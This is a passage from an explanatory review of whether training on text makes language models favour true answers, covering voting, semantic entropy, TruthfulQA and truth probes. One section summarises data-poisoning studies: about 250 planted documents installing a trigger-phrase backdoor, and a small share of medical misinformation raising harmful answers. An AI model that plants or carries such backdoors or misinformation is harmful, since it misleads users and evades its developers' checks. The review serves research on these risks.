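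The usual test exaggerates how much training favours the truth, but it is closer to what matters for self-consistency, where the correct answer also benefits when errors are split among different answers. Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions at temperature 0 and checked them with a computer algebra program. At 86 million parameters, the models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, and those trained with one false rule solved 35.5%. Both kinds of model failed every multi-step arithmetic problem, so the difference comes from the other types of problem. In factoring, for example, the models trained with random errors solved 70% and those trained with one false rule solved 38%.

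### Errors that a model can predict

A single rule is the simplest way for errors to be predictable, but errors can also follow a more complicated pattern. Krestnikov tested this with larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and only the way the program chose among them changed from one corpus to another:

- **At random.** The correct answer's share was between 54% and 57%.
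- **By the last digit of one number in the problem.** For example, the answer might be 7 too high whenever that number ends in 3. The share fell to between 43% and 45%.
- **By the sum of the last digits of two or three numbers.** This pattern is harder to learn, and the share was 48% or 49%.
- **By a fixed calculation from all the numbers, which the models never learned.** The share was between 53% and 56%.

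In the fourth case, the errors followed a rule, but the models treated them much like random ones. So the correct answer seems to lose its advantage when a model can predict from the problem which error will appear.

It is less clear what the 43% means. The models may have moved towards the false answers or become less sure of the correct one, and the saved measurements cannot separate these explanations. The problems also differed between the corpora. The correct answer remained well ahead of the error used in the corpus, with 65% of the probability shared between the two at 474 million parameters. Very roughly, that leaves 43% for the correct answer, 23% for that error and 34% for all the other wrong answers, so a vote among samples would still tend to pick the correct answer. With a single false rule, the correct answer has no such lead, because all the errors are the same.

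### What happens when most of the text is wrong

Random errors did surprisingly little harm to the correct answer's advantage as they became more numerous. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with one, two or four different random errors for each correct solution:

| Errors per correct solution | Share from frequency alone | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
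| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The gap between the last two columns grows from 6 to 16 percentage points. Part of this growth comes from differences in solution length, since the gap grows only from 7 to 11 points on problems where all the solutions are equally long. Krestnikov cautiously concludes that the advantage does not shrink as noise increases. In the four-to-one corpus, 80% of the solutions were wrong. Wrong solutions received 64% of the probability, but this was split among at least four of them, so the correct solution probably still ranked first on most problems.

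The results for a coherent falsehood are much worse. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one on 72% of the problems. This rose to 85% of the problems when 70% of the solutions were false, and to 90% when 80% were. Krestnikov measured this only for the smallest model, which has 3.5 million parameters, and used the usual test, which is fair here because each problem has only one wrong solution.

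In the earlier 60/40 example, the false answer had a probability of 60% on every question, so a large enough vote was almost always wrong. In Krestnikov's model, the probabilities differ from problem to problem, and the correct solution is the more probable one on 28% of problems. A large vote between the two solutions would therefore be wrong about 72% of the time, which is less often than in the example but still more often than a single solution taken at random from the corpus.

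### Withdrawn claims and limits

The first version of Krestnikov's paper explained the results by compression. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress text, and one false rule takes up about as little space as the true rule, while random errors need a separate entry for each problem. If compression explained the results, the truth should gain more probability as the false system becomes more complicated. Two experiments had seemed to confirm this prediction, but neither did when Krestnikov measured the share.

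In one experiment, the corpus had several false rules for each type of problem, with one picked at random each time. Going from one false rule to two raised the pass rate on the usual test from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share on the same models stayed at 48%. The pass rate rose only because the second rule split the errors between two forms. In the other experiment, the false rule stored between 1 and 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 55.6% with one constant and 51.3% with 64, so it didn't rise as the false rule became more complex.

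Krestnikov withdrew the claim about complexity, along with the claims that models favour coherent errors over the truth and that the truth's advantage over random errors appears at every model size. Compression remains in the paper's title, but now only as a possible interpretation.

The rule with one constant is an exception to the general pattern. It is a coherent falsehood, since it makes the same mistake in every problem, yet the correct solution still had 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, which may be relevant, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Models can therefore favor the truth over a coherent falsehood, under conditions nobody has yet identified.

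Cross-checks may also help. When Krestnikov's training text included added steps that verified results against other kinds of problem, the smallest model's pass rate against a coherent rule rose from 47% to 71%. This result relies on the usual test alone, so it may be exaggerated.

There is less evidence outside mathematics. In the Wikipedia paragraphs with consistently replaced names, models gave the true version a higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter out the false version there either. For randomly replaced names, there are too many possible false paragraphs to add up their probabilities, so Krestnikov draws no conclusion. Most natural text would present the same problem. All the models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the largest saw less than half of their corpus, so the paper makes no claims about models that people use.

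### Recognizing truthful kinds of writers

Krestnikov's problems contain no clues about who wrote each solution, but real text contains such clues. For example, an encyclopedia entry and a conspiracy website differ in style as well as accuracy. A model that learns to link style with accuracy could give a careful minority's answer when a question resembles text written by careful people.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed an explanation for how models learn to separate truth from falsehood without labels. They hypothesized that truthful writers on different subjects share some features, such as a formal style, and that a model learns to represent these writers as a group. They call what the group has in common a *persona*. In their account, the model infers a persona from the text so far and continues in the same manner.

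They tested the hypothesis on Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions, with questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. A simple classifier using only the model's internal activations during the question could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%.

The researchers then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. The share of answers that human judges rated truthful rose from 32% to 58%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 7%. Training on ordinary trivia did not help, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the gain. However, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model can improve by learning to say "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions,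 the truthful training raised the figure only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

In a smaller experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested whether the structure of the corpus matters. They trained models from scratch on equations by several invented authors, with the author's name before each equation. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one, so "3 op 2" might be 5 for one author and 1 for another. In one corpus, some authors were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. The researchers then tested the model on new authors who had used only three of the four operators. The model predicted that reliable authors would use the fourth operator's true meaning and that unreliable authors would use its false one.

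In the other corpus, each of the original authors was right about some operators and wrong about others, so there was no truthful group. The corpus still contained every correct answer, but the model no longer clearly extended authors' reliability to the fourth operator. It even predicted a false answer from the most truthful of the new authors. In the corpus with a truthful group, the researchers could read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever author it was imitating. This suggests that the model computed both answers and selected the one that fit the author.

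If larger models work similarly, this is one reason why the wording of a question can change the answer. Suppose that 40% of the passages on a question come from reference works, which are wrong 30% of the time, and 60% come from forums, which are wrong 80% of the time. The corpus is then 60% false, as before. If the model matches the part of the corpus that the question resembles, a majority vote of 25 samples is wrong only about 2% of the time when the question is worded like a reference work, but almost always wrong when it is worded like a forum post. A misconception that is also common in reference works would win the vote with either wording.

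### How a truth signal can emerge

Earlier research found that a single linear classifier can separate many language models' internal activations for true and false statements across many subjects. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that does not depend on style. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false near false, then judging whether one statement is true helps a model predict the next.

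They built an artificial corpus of paired statements, such as one about the capital of France followed by one about Churchill's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both statements are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that remembers the correct answers can do better still if it notices whether the first statement was right. When there are very many possible answers, the saving in its prediction of the second one approaches

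$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. This is 1 bit if half of the pairs are false, and 0.08 bits if 1% are.

Even with the smaller incentive from 1% false pairs, a one-layer model learned to tell true statements from false ones, and it did so in two phases. Within 1,000 batches of text, it had memorized the correct answers and predicted them even after a false first statement. Its activations began to separate true from false first statements only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time it became less confident in the memorized answer after a false one. The model does this by comparing the memorized answer with the one in the first statement. If they match, parts of their representations cancel. A later step that rescales the activations then turns the difference in size into a difference in confidence.

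In this experiment, the model's only standard of truth is the answer that occurs most often with a given subject. If most of the corpus named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same mechanism would presumably lead the model to treat "Canberra" as a sign of unreliable text and become less confident in whatever came next. Such a signal can help against rare, scattered errors, but it would reinforce a falsehood that most of the corpus repeats.

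Some evidence suggests that real text has this structure. In 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this type normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a meeting did not take place, the meeting would be labelled "false", so the result provides little evidence about how misinformation clusters.

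Their test on Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, is more direct. After two false statements, the model was about 4.5 times less likely to complete the next statement correctly than after true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction associated with true statements tended to raise this probability again, even after false context. A few false statements in a prompt can therefore lower the chance of a correct answer in every sample drawn from that prompt.

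### Small amounts of coordinated falsehood

The experiments so far used corpora in which much of the text was wrong, or in which the errors had no purpose. Someone who wants to influence a model can also plant text in its training data, which is known as data poisoning. According to the review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, poisoning can make a model answer ordinary questions with misinformation, or it can install a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt.

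In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus. The documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Whether this worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

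Souly and colleagues did not test factual beliefs, so their results do not show that 250 documents could change what a large model answers about vaccines or history. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The two cases may differ because models are trained to predict the next token. An unusual trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so the poisoned documents supply nearly all the text that shows what follows it, however large the corpus is. A false claim about a well-known subject competes with all the accurate text about that subject, which normally grows with the corpus. Even for backdoors, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect in some of the study's experiments.

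According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues replaced or supplemented 0.001% of a training corpus with medical misinformation in a 2025 study, and harmful completions rose by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem.

Such a small percentage can matter if accurate text on the subject is scarce. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If all of them repeated the same false claim about a treatment that only 5,000 accurate documents discussed, two thirds of the documents on that treatment would contain the false claim. Real propaganda can also target subjects that few accurate documents cover.

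Repeated sampling would not expose a claim planted this way, because every sample comes from the same poisoned model. Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against a structured database of medical knowledge. This check caught 92% of the harmful answers, and 81% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

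## How well repeated answers from one model predict correctness

Krestnikov could count the false training passages relevant to a small model's answer, but nobody outside the developers can do this for a commercial model. Researchers can still test such a model on a benchmark, a set of questions whose correct answers are known, and check the votes against these *reference answers*.

Benchmarks can test whether the most common answer among many samples is right more often than a single answer. They can also test whether an answer with a high agreement rate is probably right. These two claims are easy to confuse, but the first can hold without the second. In the earlier example, voting raised accuracy even though the agreement rate was about the same for true and false answers.

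### The original gains from voting

Wang and colleagues compared a vote among 40 sampled answers with a single answer generated at temperature 0. The table gives some of their results for PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The last column is the gain in accuracy from voting, divided by the share of single answers that were wrong.

| Benchmark | Single answer | Vote of 40 | Errors removed |
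|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 74.4% | 41% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 75.3% | 81.6% | 26% |
| ARC-challenge (science questions) | 85.2% | 88.7% | 24% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 35.8% | 48.3% | 19% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 79.0% | 80.7% | 8% |

Voting removed the largest share of errors on GSM8K, where an answer can be any number, so wrong answers can easily differ from one another. AQuA also tests mathematics, but it offers only a few answer options, so wrong answers are more likely to match. This may partly explain why voting removed a smaller share of errors on AQuA, though AQuA is also harder.

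In most cases, the first 5 or 10 samples brought most of the gain from voting. Weak models gained less. The accuracy of UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, it got nothing right with or without voting.

A vote also checks only the final answer. One StrategyQA question asks whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. The model's single answer was a wrong "yes", while two of its samples correctly said "no". One of those two cited population figures that Wang and colleagues admit were not exactly right.

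### Voting with newer models

Newer models make fewer errors on these benchmarks, so voting has less to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 98% of the time with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which cost about 15 times as much as one. In this test, a second model picked the most consistent response, so it was not strictly a vote. On HotpotQA, where questions need facts from several documents, the smaller Flash-Lite model gained 0.4 percentage points from 20 samples, or one more correct answer on the 250 questions used.

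*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives a larger and better controlled comparison. Eight open-weight models each answered 1,171 problems eight times. Four were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. On MATH-500, a vote of eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and by 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models gained less because they had far fewer errors to begin with, and voting removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'. These gains took eight times as much compute as a single answer.

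Two pairs in this study are really the same Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode switched on or off, so the parameters are identical. This allowed Althoubi to test whether reasoning makes errors more scattered or more shared. If a problem has $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$, the probability that two wrong samples match is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If six wrong samples split 4 to 2 between two answers, the probability that two of them picked at random match is $C = (12+2)/30$, or 47%. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons with enough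 data.

Reasoning made errors less common but more alike. Fewer than half of the samples were right on 37% of problems without reasoning and on 14% with it. On those problems, voting found the correct answer 10% of the time for reasoning models and 14% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Althoubi tried giving more weight to samples in which the model seemed more confident, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote.

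Voting sometimes lowers accuracy. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote among three answers lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions with four options. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three Gemini runs scored 77.4% on questions about videos, compared with 78.5% for a single run. When Gemini was wrong, at least two of the runs often contained the same misreading, such as counting one person twice across two shots. Differences this small may be partly due to chance.

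Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Majority voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise average accuracy, if the gains on the other questions are large enough. A large vote usually lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. Qwen's votes were wrong on 63% of questions, so accuracy should be expected to fall on most questions.

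In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated that, for two very small models, an ideal rule for choosing which questions to put to a vote would beat a routine vote of five with less than a third of the computation. But the ideal rule requires knowing the reference answers. Bahuguna tried a practical rule, which accepts the leading answer if at least 75% of the first eight samples agree and otherwise takes a vote of 64. It needed about a third fewer samples than always taking the full vote, but it was no more accurate. Early agreement indicated that the vote was unlikely to change, but not whether the answer was right.

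### How often high agreement goes with a wrong answer

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested the second claim with 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples for each question at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

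Ding calculated the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the modal answer was correct. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. These values are hard to interpret because a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot reach 1. If we ignore ties, a correct modal answer has a higher agreement rate than a wrong one about 62% of the time at the lowest correlation and about 86% at the highest, compared with 50% by chance. The correlations were mostly higher on AIME, where wrong answers can be spread over hundreds of numbers, than on GPQA, where each question has only three wrong options.

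The table shows the results on GPQA:

| Model | Average agreement rate | Modal answer right | Agreement of at least 80% | Wrong despite such agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% of results | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% of results | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason first | 79% | 58% | 59% of results | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% of results | 48% |

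GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than mini. Its most frequent answer to a question was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when the agreement rate was at least 80%, which implies about 35% when agreement was lower. Agreement was therefore somewhat informative, but even answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong almost half the time.

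Asking mini for written reasoning lowered its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28% on a matched set of questions. This matters because self-consistency normally includes written reasoning, and the 48% figure came from prompts with no request for it.

Different prompts often led to the same error. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every person who tested GPT-4.1 got mostly wrong samples with an agreement rate of at least 80%. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the benchmark, since Ding suspects that a few questions are ambiguous or have the wrong reference answer.

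Part of the agreement also came from the order of the options. Ding tested two models on 48 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D, using the original order and two random ones. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. A preference for certain letters is a shared error because it biases every sample in the same direction. Shuffling the options separately for each sample would scatter these errors.

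Mini's accuracy also fell, from 50% to 29%. A preference for certain letters does not obviously explain this, because the correct answers were evenly spread across the letters to begin with. Mini may have seen some of the questions in their original order during training, or the fall may have been partly chance, since the margins of error overlap.

Ding then ran a smaller check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of the 48 questions. When at least 80% of a model's samples agreed, Haiku 4.5 was wrong 43% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 20% and Opus 4.7 36%. Opus gave the most consistent answers but got two or three fewer questions right than Sonnet. The Claude models and GPT-4.1 also shared some of their wrong answers, so votes across models can have the same problem.

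GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the main study included no reasoning models, so its 48% figure should not be applied to today's leading models. The participants also did not record the exact model versions. When Ding repeated part of the test with fixed versions, GPT-4.1's repeated answers again agreed more than mini's, 89% against 82%, with the same accuracy of 48%.

Agreement can be a much better signal elsewhere. In Althoubi's tests of Qwen3, correct answers had higher agreement than wrong ones 81% to 96% of the time, depending on the benchmark, model size and reasoning mode. The figures were slightly lower with reasoning on, as we would expect if reasoning makes errors more alike. For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA, the figure was only 61%. Althoubi estimates that 53% of Gemma's correct answers were lucky guesses. No measure based on the model's own output can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky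 ones, so even the best such measure would have reached only about 74%.

### Semantic entropy

Votes are harder to count when the answers are sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
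2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Another language model judges this.
3. Add up the probability of each group $c$, and calculate how widely the probability is spread:

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If they fall into two groups by meaning, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, it is 0.50. If all ten have different meanings and equal probabilities, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the answer may be wrong. When a developer does not reveal the probabilities, the share of samples in each group works about as well.

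Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and arithmetic, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen correct answer is rated more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.698. Grouping answers by meaning can fail, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so wrongly flagged a correct answer.

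The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are scattered errors where the wrong answer changes arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Their definition explicitly excludes systematic faulty reasoning and cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception. The method's good results suggest that scattered errors made up much of what these models got wrong on ordinary questions.

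Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the excluded cases. They collected wrong answers that a model repeated, with the same meaning, in all 15 samples at temperature 0.5. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. This gap follows almost by definition, since errors chosen for perfect agreement will have very low entropy. Other methods also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC of a classifier trained on the model's internal activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

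Tan and colleagues also compared models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this pattern continues, repeated sampling will fail to detect a growing share of the remaining errors.

### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

Unlike most of these benchmarks, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was designed around falsehoods that people repeat. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans call such answers *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that have a high probability because of the text the model learned from.

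TruthfulQA sampled several GPT-3 answers to each draft question and discarded the questions that the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. It then added 380 questions without testing them on the model. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access reached 94%. "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative.

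Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but useless answer about mirrors reflecting light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues attribute the trend to larger models learning their training text better, including its misconceptions.

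Lin and colleagues tested an alternative explanation, that the questions were worded confusingly. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form, and larger models did better on these questions. Rewording the original questions hardly changed the scores. This is good evidence that the wording alone was not the cause, although Lin and colleagues could not rule out subtler weaknesses unrelated to imitation.

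The finding about size has not lasted. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that scores now seem to improve with size, even in models that have had only pre-training. Models with further training score much higher than pre-trained models of the same general ability, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, probably scored close to humans on a new two-option version. But Evans and colleagues point out that developers may have targeted TruthfulQA, or questions like it, in that further training. A high score on these well-known misconceptions is therefore weaker evidence that a model will avoid less famous ones.

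The benchmark also has faults. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a few simple rules, applied without reading the questions, could score 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version. The two-option version was meant to fix this, but *Judging by the cover* reports that surface features, such as length and the number of negations, still help distinguish its true answers from its false ones. *HalluLens* (2025) adds that some reference answers are wrong or out of date.

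Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, provide a direct test of voting on TruthfulQA. They drew ten samples per question from three models and used the older multiple-choice version. The table compares the results with those on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Model | TruthfulQA, one sample and vote | Errors removed | MATH, one sample and vote | Errors removed |
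|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2%, 63.0% | 14% | 39.4%, 52.5% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.6%, 75.2% | 9% | 71.9%, 76.7% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.9%, 75.0% | 4% | 65.1%, 68.6% | 10% |

Voting did not make these models less truthful on average, though it would have if they had favoured the misconception on most questions. But it removed a smaller share of errors than in mathematics, and the most common answer was still wrong on 25% to 37% of the questions, all of which are false majorities. A user would need to know the agreement rate in these cases, but the averages do not show it.

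The gains were also small when the models wrote full sentences. Oh and Lee's method, which picks the response most similar in meaning to the others, raised the share of truthful answers by 3.6 percentage points for the smaller Llama model, 1.3 for Qwen and 0.8 for the larger Llama. For all three models, more than half of the chosen answers were still untruthful.

### What benchmarks cannot show about the cause

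A model might say in all 40 samples that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because its training corpus repeats this claim more often than the correction. Alternatively, human raters may have preferred the more cautious-sounding warning during later training, or the question's opening words, "What happens if", may have suggested that something must happen. All three explanations predict the same 40 answers, so the benchmark score can't distinguish between them. Tan and colleagues leave open whether consistent errors come from misconceptions in the corpus or from supervised fine-tuning, and Ding does not identify the cause of GPT-4.1's high agreement.

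Researchers can test the third explanation by rewording questions or shuffling options, as Lin and colleagues and Ding did. They can test the second by comparing the model before and after later training. To test the first, they need to count the claims about knuckles in the corpus, but they can only show that the frequency of those claims caused the model's answer by training a model on a changed corpus. Outsiders can seldom test the first two explanations on commercial models, because developers rarely publish the corpus or earlier versions of the model.

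## Searching for truth through logical consistency

True statements never contradict one another, so when a model's answers to related questions do, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct answers. This can expose errors that repeated sampling might miss. Several research groups have also tried to find the truth by searching for the most consistent set of answers. This is harder to justify, because false answers can be consistent with one another too.

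### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to recover what a model had learned even when it wrote something false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, therefore reads the model's internal activations and ignores its text. It needs a set of yes-or-no questions but no reference answers:

1. Write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Of "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", exactly one is true.
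2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise, the clearest difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Train a probe, a simple classifier that turns the activations into a number between 0 and 1. This number is meant to be the probability that the text is true.

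If the probe gives $p^+$ to the "Yes" text and $p^-$ to the "No" text, the loss for that question is

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by giving 0.5 to every text, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, and 1 and 0 have a loss of 0.

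A probe that gives 1 to every false text and 0 to every true one also has zero loss, so the method separates the texts into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues used the reference answers to choose in their evaluations, although they also describe a way to choose without them.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and probes trained on reference answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probes stayed accurate, at 83.8%. That is encouraging, but the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models. The datasets covered tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive, and none of them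 focused on popular misconceptions.

### Why any feature can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model to be as consistent as truth. But *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss.

A probe can achieve the best possible loss by tracking an irrelevant property, such as whether a question has an even number of words. Let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if not. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ answers "yes" to every question with an even number of words. The first term of its loss is $(h-h)^2 = 0$, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

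They also proved that imperfect probes have the same problem. One way to see this is to swap $p^+$ and $p^-$ for a single question, which changes neither term of the loss but reverses the answer. With 100 questions, $2^{100}$ sets of answers therefore have the same loss. As with votes, identifying the truth from the data requires some outside assumption.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A simple probe cannot express every property, and training is likely to find the one most prominent in the activations. That could be truth, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which property the method finds in practice.

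The experiments used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one test, each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" ones. In a more realistic test, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion as Alice's view of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

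In a third test, the prompt included earlier examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, misclassified texts about companies, but it didn't give her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the probes then misclassified new texts about companies as Alice would, while remaining accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. In the second test, for example, a probe could succeed by checking whether either "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt. But that probe would also fail to find the right answer.

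### Replies to the objection

One reply, from Collin Burns in 2022, is that a model may have only a few features that behave like truth, so people could inspect them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because predicting web text is easier for a model that represents what different political groups, cultures and superstitious people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs may be consistent. Adding more rules of logic would not help much if these beliefs satisfy them too.

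Some evidence suggests that models represent truth and popular belief separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that one direction in a model's activations separates what people of a past era believed from what they did not, and that this direction is nearly unrelated to the direction for truth. However, the researchers found these directions using labelled examples, and a search without labels could find either one. The paper also warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

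Another response is to improve the method's mathematics. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) turns the search into a problem with an exact solution, which gives similar accuracy and no longer depends on random starting values. The results are therefore more consistent, but the probe may still find Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

It is also unclear how much the consistency rule contributed. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, does not use the rule. Farquhar and colleagues reported that it made similar predictions to the consistency-based method, and Scott Emmons had earlier found it 97% to 98% as effective. Most of the method's performance may have come from the contrast pairs.

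### Internal coherence maximization

Contrast-consistent search compares each statement only with its own negation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization, which also uses the connections between different statements. The method takes a set of unlabelled statements and marks each one true or false. Developers can then train a model on these *pseudo-labels*, which are model-produced answers used in training as if they were reference answers.

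The method looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\bigr) - I(D)$$

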